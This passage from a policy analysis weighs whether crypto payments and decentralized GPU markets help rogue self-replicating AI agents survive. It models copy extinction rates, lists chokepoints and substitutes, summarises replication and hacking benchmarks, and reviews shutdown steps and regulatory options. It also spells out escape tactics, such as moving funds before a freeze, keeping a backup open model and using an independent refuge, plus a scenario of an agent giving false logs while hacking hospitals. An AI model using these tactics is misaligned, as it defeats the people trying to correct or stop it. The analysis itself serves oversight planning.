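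Dogariu and Pouwelse tested nearly unchanged software on a workstation, with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack's market. In the first run, one server started with €10,000 and had no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153.

A server cost €3.27 a day, so the same €10,000 could have kept a single server running for more than eight years. Children spread the money over more machines, which would help if a host evicted one of them, but they also used it up much sooner. An agent without a steady income would have to choose between spreading its money over more machines and making it last longer.

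In the second run, the servers received regular income. The fleet survived for 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths, until the workstation crashed. But the researchers had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their Bitcoin network lost about half of the payments. Even after those losses, the servers received roughly five times what they needed while payments were running. The researchers paused the income whenever the fleet reached 60 servers, because the workstation couldn't handle many more.

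Less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster while income was flowing and didn't die more often during pauses in income. The researchers suspect that the pauses were too short for caution to help. Longer pauses might favour servers that save more.

The paper calls EternalSeedBox the first agent of its kind "operating on real payment infrastructure", but neither run used real money or real rented servers. Nobody paid for the videos, and the researchers leave open how to persuade people to pay. Storage on the fleet would cost about €241 per terabyte each month, roughly ten times the normal commercial price. The researchers think people might pay this for material that other services refuse to carry.

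The fleet isn't ownerless yet either. Every server checks an online code repository once a minute and installs whatever is there without verifying who wrote it, so whoever controls the repository could shut down the whole fleet with one update. SporeStack, its only supplier, could also refuse to rent to it.

### Who can cut off an agent's money or model

Automaton and several new payment systems for agents use stablecoins. Unlike Bitcoin, stablecoins have issuers who can freeze or confiscate funds, as Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Exchanges can also refuse to turn an agent's cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Both powers are limited, because some exchanges barely check their customers and criminals still use stablecoins to launder money.

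An agent could replace most of these suppliers, at a price.

| What the agent uses | Who can refuse | Substitute | Cost of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | The issuer | Bitcoin or ether | The price may fall before the rent is due |
| Ordinary money | A bank, exchange or payment company | Suppliers that accept cryptocurrency | Fewer suppliers to choose from |
| A closed model | Its developer or a reseller | An open model from a company such as Venice.ai | A somewhat weaker model, and still one seller |
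| An open model from a company | That company | The same model on rented GPUs | About $34 a day for a small model, or $806 for *Kimi K3* |

If an agent kept 90 days' rent in ether and ether's price halved, it would have 45 days' rent left. It could keep a larger reserve, but would then lose more if somebody stole its key.

How quickly a freeze stops an agent depends on how far ahead the agent has paid for hosting. An agent that has prepaid a month's rent could keep running for up to a month without access to its wallet. On Akash, the minimum deposit for a $6-an-hour machine covers only 50 minutes. The issuer also has to know which wallet to freeze, and the agent may move its money first.

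Agents can lose money through mistakes or attacks, even if no issuer freezes their funds. Marino and Juels describe an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. If an agent has no owner to replace the money, a loss like this could end it, just as a freeze could.

Agents may be slow to earn back what they spend. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents limited budgets and left them to find their own ways to survive. After about 12 weeks, the researchers reported a first income from outside the project. Many ways of making money were blocked, and the agents' mass posting attracted little interest. People also had to create accounts for the agents and repair failures. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up every five minutes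 and going back to sleep.

A model supplier can act against an agent faster than a stablecoin issuer can, because an agent that pays for each model response can't continue without the next one. Hu and colleagues note that closing an account or withdrawing a model can halt such an agent instantly. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's networks in July 2026 needed no outside supplier, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's own machines.

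An agent could prepare for this by keeping an open model ready as a backup. Raschka estimates that the best open models are only about three months behind, so the agent might lose little ability by switching. Cost would be the bigger problem, since the agent would pay for its rented GPUs even when it had no work.

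## How much permissionless infrastructure adds to a rogue agent's chance of survival

An agent could avoid depending on a single host without a permissionless network, by renting servers from a dozen ordinary cloud companies or breaking into other people's machines. Permissionless networks therefore matter only if they help an agent last longer than it would on rented or hacked machines alone. This mainly concerns rogue agents that people are trying to stop, since an agent nobody objects to can stay on an ordinary cloud for as long as it pays.

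### Two conditions for survival

Qu and colleagues give two conditions an agent must meet to keep going without a sponsor. Its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least cover its running costs:

$$E[R]\ \ge\ C_{\text{model}}+C_{\text{tools}}+C_{\text{servers}}+C_{\text{payment fees}}+C_{\text{failed attempts}}$$

New copies must also appear faster than others take them down:

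$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}>\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The evidence that agents can meet the revenue condition is thin. Qu and colleagues cite benchmarks in which agents earned more than they cost, but most such benchmarks give the agent one isolated task at a time. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day. An agent that earned that much and ran on M2.5 would have less than $5 a day left for all other expenses, including running copies of itself.

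### How likely a family of copies is to die out

Suppose that each copy starts new copies at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day, that hosts or police remove each copy at an average rate of $\mu$ a day, and that all of this happens independently. Let $q$ be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either someone removes the copy before it reproduces, which has a probability of $\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$, or it makes a second copy first. In that case both lines have to die out, which has a probability of $q^2$. So

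$$q=\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,q^2$$

This equation has two solutions, $q=1$ and $q=\mu/\lambda$, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. Extinction is therefore certain unless $\lambda$ is greater than $\mu$, in which case $n$ copies all die out with probability $(\mu/\lambda)^n$.

For example, if a copy reproduces every ten days on average ($\lambda=0.10$) and lasts 20 days on average ($\mu=0.05$), three copies die out with probability

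$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.10}\right)^3=0.125$$

An agent can therefore satisfy Qu and colleagues' second condition and still have a one-in-eight chance of extinction. Most of the risk comes early, while the agent has few copies. With ten copies, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

When $\lambda$ is less than $\mu$, the line started by one copy lasts an average of $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu-\lambda}$ days. In the table, $\mu$ stays at 0.05 and only the copying rate, $\lambda$, changes.

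| New copies per day ($\lambda$) | What happens to the line started by one copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lasts 20 days on average |
| 0.04 | Lasts 40 days on average |
| 0.045 | Lasts 51 days on average |
| 0.06 | Has a 17% chance of surviving indefinitely |
| 0.10 | Has a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely |

If permissionless networks raised an agent's copying rate from 0.04 to 0.045, it would last 11 days longer. If they raised the rate to 0.06, it might never die out. An agent that already had a rate of 0.10 would gain much less, since an increase to 0.11 would only reduce the chance that three copies all die out from 12.5% to 9.4%. The networks would therefore matter most to an agent whose copying rate without them was close to the threshold for surviving indefinitely.

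### How cost limits copying

A family of agents that made new copies at a rate of 0.10 per copy per day and lost them at a rate of 0.05 would double about every two weeks. Three copies would become roughly 250 million within a year, so the family would run out of money or hosts long before then.

An agent that only just covers its costs can't afford any copies. Suppose that it costs $C$ dollars a day to run, earns $R$, and has to give each new copy $d$ days' running costs in advance. Its rate of copying is then at most

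$$\lambda=\frac{R-C}{dC}$$

and for this to exceed $\mu$, its revenue must satisfy

$$R>(1+\mu d)\,C$$

If copies last 20 days on average and each needs ten days' costs in advance, the agent must earn more than 1.5 times its running costs. That is more than $51 a day for a small model on one H100, which costs $34 a day to run, and more than $1,209 a day for *Kimi K3*, which costs $806.

The blogging agent would fail this test. Even if it spent nothing on servers, it would need about 53 days to save the $240 for one copy, so it would make about 0.02 copies a day. The agent and its copies would die out even though each one covered its own costs.

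Copies may also compete with each other for work. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball expects many agents to look for freelance jobs on sites such as Upwork, driving prices down until the work barely pays for their computation. Agents earning that little could survive only where nobody was removing them. Ball thinks many would turn to crime because it can pay better.

An agent that breaks into machines pays no rent, so its copying rate depends mainly on how quickly it can find suitable ones.

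### When all the copies share a chokepoint

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that copies fail independently. Suppose that they all buy answers from one model company, and that on average such a company notices and cuts them off once a year. The chance of escaping this for $t$ years is $e^{-t}$, so three copies with the original rates have a chance of about

$$0.875\,e^{-t}$$

of still having a surviving family after $t$ years, for periods of a year or more. That is 32% after one year, 12% after two and 0.6% after five. Starting with 30 copies instead of three would raise the one-year figure only to 37%, because the company can cut off 30 copies as easily as three.

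But if ten copies survive the cutoff because they don't use that company, and they keep copying at the old rate, they have only about a 0.1% chance of dying out. A family that lost nine-tenths of its copies would be back to its old size in about 46 days.

A small refuge can therefore improve an agent's chance of survival far more than its share of the world's GPUs suggests. This is probably the best reason to take permissionless networks seriously despite their size. But the refuge has to be independent of the agent's other hosts in practice. A copy on Akash that uses the same model company as the other copies will stop when that company cuts them off, and one that shares their wallet may lose its money when they do. An ordinary hosting company in another country could also serve as a refuge.

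### What tests of AI models show

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 simplified tasks that test skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The tasks come from a set of tests called *RepliBench*. In its first results, also from 2025, models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks or set up lasting copies of themselves. In the institute's later results, the best models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto machines and staying there. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without prompting.

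*SOCK* (2025), a different benchmark, reports success on 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, also in a controlled setting.

Models have improved considerably since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a server and start a working copy of an openly released model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs and succeeded in a third of the rest. In a separate test, a small open model given a single prompt copied itself onto three machines in different countries, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

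The researchers deliberately made the servers easy to break into and told the agents where to find them. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, compares the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues agree that real servers have more defences. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs.

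Their results therefore show that copying can be quick, but not how often an agent could find a new host. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed half of an agent's copies within ten days, at a steady rate, $\mu$ would be about 0.069 per day. Each copy would then need to take over a new machine about once every two weeks to keep the number of copies from falling. Defenders might notice a busy GPU sooner than an ordinary intrusion.

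An agent that lost its weights could download them again if they were published. Otherwise, it would have trouble rebuilding itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that small language models can reproduce by training a new model on their own output, but that this is still technically and economically infeasible for large ones.

By September 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) had counted three major incidents outside deliberate tests in which agents got out of the software meant to contain them. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) says that agents have already broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical. No one has therefore measured how long an escaped agent survives on any kind of host.

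### The case that the networks matter

Qu and colleagues argue that the parts of a self-sovereign agent already exist, including cryptocurrency wallets, cloud machines that software can rent, and agents that do paid work. They accept that cloud companies, platforms and governments can make such agents rarer, but say this control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries.

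That conclusion doesn't fit well with their own condition for survival. If companies and governments remove copies faster than new ones appear, every family eventually dies out, and there would be agents only as long as people kept releasing new ones. Some people probably would, since Ball reports meeting several who intend to. But a steady supply of agents that each last a few weeks is a much smaller problem than one family that keeps growing.

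Hu and Rong make a stronger argument that decentralized networks in particular help a rogue agent survive. They argue that the cable company, the blockchain's operators, the GPU owner and the chip maker each have a reason not to take responsibility for what the agent does, so a regulator may find nobody able to carry out an order. If one copy of an open-source agent stops, anyone can also start another.

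The owner of a GPU can unplug it without knowing what the agent running on it is doing, so Hu and Rong's argument is stronger for payments than for computing. No bank has to approve a Bitcoin payment, and miners with more than half of Bitcoin's computing power would have to act together to block one permanently.

The networks may help a rogue agent most by giving it a way to pay for services. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent without a legal identity has trouble opening a bank account. It can still pay ordinary companies that accept cryptocurrency, such as SporeStack and OpenRouter. A blockchain can therefore help an agent survive even if it never runs on a decentralized GPU marketplace. A thief could also rent servers with stolen card details, but would probably lose the servers once the cardholder complained.

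Ball's essay supports the view that self-sovereign agents are coming, but not that permissionless networks are important to them. He imagines groups of agents spread over dozens of cloud companies, possibly using models from several developers. If such a group were as hard to dismantle as he expects, it would have little need for a permissionless network like Akash.

### The case that they add little

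The GPU marketplaces are small. In the first quarter of 2026, Akash had an average of 334 GPUs, of which customers were using 84. If each idle GPU could run one copy of a small model, three copies multiplying by 5% a day would fill them all in about 88 days. The idle GPUs could hold at most ten copies of *Kimi K3*, even if they were all H100s.

Ten copies would be enough for the refuge in the example. But ten copies of Kimi K3 would cost about $8,060 a day, nearly three times what all of Akash's customers were paying in early 2026, so providers would probably notice. Ten copies of a small model would cost $340 a day and attract much less attention, which makes a refuge on Akash more plausible for a weaker agent.

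Akash's low prices might also help an agent survive. An H100 costs about $34 a day there, compared with $104 at Amazon. An agent earning $60 a day could survive and copy itself at the lower price but would go bankrupt at the higher one. But an agent could also rent cheaper hardware from ordinary cloud providers. Air and colleagues put the price of an older A100 there at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, and an A100 was enough for the small models in their test. Akash's price also helps only if a machine is available.

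Akash's providers can also evict an agent that brings complaints, even if a TEE hides its work from them.

The networks' other services would probably make less difference. Tor can hide a copy's address, but it can do this even if the copy runs on a server at any hosting company. Blockchain names and messages can help copies find each other, as they already do for malware. Decentralized storage is cheap, but an agent could keep its memory on several rented servers instead.

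On this evidence, an agent that could already earn money and avoid removal on ordinary machines would gain little from decentralized GPUs, though one just short of being able to do so might gain a lot. Cryptocurrency could help either agent rent machines without a bank account, so removing the decentralized GPU marketplaces but not cryptocurrency would take away only part of the networks' advantage.

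### Finding a machine and cutting its power

If nobody who hosts an agent will stop it, the authorities might try to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not legally do this quickly. The paper describes cutting power from the grid as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and most expensive.

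| Step | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach them |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | One of many connections stays open |
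| Cut power from the grid | Backup power keeps the machines on, or the agent uses machines abroad |

Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connections. Colgan and colleagues think the most realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. They also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

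In their main example, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data centre, without using any permissionless network. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, while giving the company false logs. Much of the difficulty in stopping an agent therefore exists on ordinary infrastructure too.

A decentralized marketplace would make some of these steps harder and others easier. A US court might have to deal with dozens of small providers, some of them abroad, instead of one large data centre. But a hobbyist's home is less likely to have a backup generator, and the authorities could use Akash's public lease records to trace an agent's account to its provider. An agent on a hacked server would leave no lease record.

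Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly restart elsewhere. If an agent can move faster than the authorities can detect it and issue an order, they write, cutting the power probably won't work. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, so an agent with another host ready could easily move while a court was still considering the application. Investigators would have to find most of the agent's machines first, then stop them at about the same time.

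### Comparing the possible responses

Governments could respond by speeding up removal, making copying harder or making money less useful to a rogue agent. They could also decide that the networks add too little risk to justify new rules.

| Response | Effect on a rogue agent | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Providers must act on detailed complaints | Hosts remove known copies sooner | False complaints may bring down lawful customers |
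| Providers must identify customers | New machines are harder to rent | Providers hold more personal data, and anonymous users lose access |
| Stablecoin issuers and exchanges freeze its money | All copies may run short at once | Mistaken freezes hurt innocent people |
| Agents must have identifiers | Lawful businesses can refuse known criminal agents | The system could weaken people's anonymity too |
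| No new rules for the networks | None | Someone must watch for changes in the risk |

A duty to act on complaints could greatly reduce a rogue agent's chance of survival even if removal weren't instant. With the original copying rate of 0.10, reducing a copy's average life from 20 days to 12 would raise three copies' chance of extinction from 12.5% to about 58%. Reducing it to less than ten days would make extinction certain. The duty would have to cover ordinary clouds as well, or copies could move there. It also wouldn't help find machines that had attracted no complaints.

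If customer checks halved the copying rate from 0.10 to 0.05, it would equal the removal rate and the family of agents would eventually die out. But models have probably become better at passing such checks since the first *RepliBench* tests. Agents could also pay people to rent machines for them. Qu and colleagues describe a website, RentaHuman, where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. Customer checks would not stop agents from running on hacked servers.

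Governments could limit identity checks to large rentals. Ball would preserve anonymous speech but not anonymous access to large amounts of computing power. If a provider asked for identification only from customers renting 24 or more H100s, most hobbyists would be unaffected, but a small agent needing one GPU would also avoid the check.

If investigators know which wallets an agent's copies use, freezing the funds can cut off money even to copies whose machines nobody has found. This works best when copies share a wallet and haven't prepaid much rent. Qu and colleagues suggest giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine an agent, seize its assets or require it to carry insurance. They warn that people might use this status to escape blame for agents they released, and would keep those people liable too. Whatever its legal status, it would be hard to force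 an agent that held only Bitcoin to pay.

Ball's identifiers are meant to separate lawful agents from criminal ones. Businesses could trace an owned agent to its owner, and could deal with an ownerless agent until someone flagged it for crime. One version would punish every self-sovereign agent using the same AI model if enough of them broke the law. Ball hopes this would give AI systems a reason to align the successors they help develop, but it would also punish lawful agents for crimes they had no part in.

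Hu and Rong mention early proposals for identifying agents, including ERC-8004, which would combine agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum. Ball thinks nobody is close to building the system he has in mind, which would also require identifiers for people. A criminal agent could continue without an identifier if it bought from other criminals or from businesses that didn't check for one.

Qu and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated renting and making fully automated purchases slower or more expensive. These measures could apply to every kind of host, but a detector would need to avoid flagging the many lawful companies that start and stop servers automatically.

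Leaving the networks alone would protect journalists who use Tor and people who rent out spare GPUs. It would also avoid spending much effort on marketplaces with a few hundred processors while the same agent could still use ordinary clouds and badly secured servers. Governments could still enforce existing laws against a provider that knowingly helped an agent commit crimes. The case for leaving the networks alone would weaken if the marketplaces grew, particularly if they could reliably supply machines for large models.
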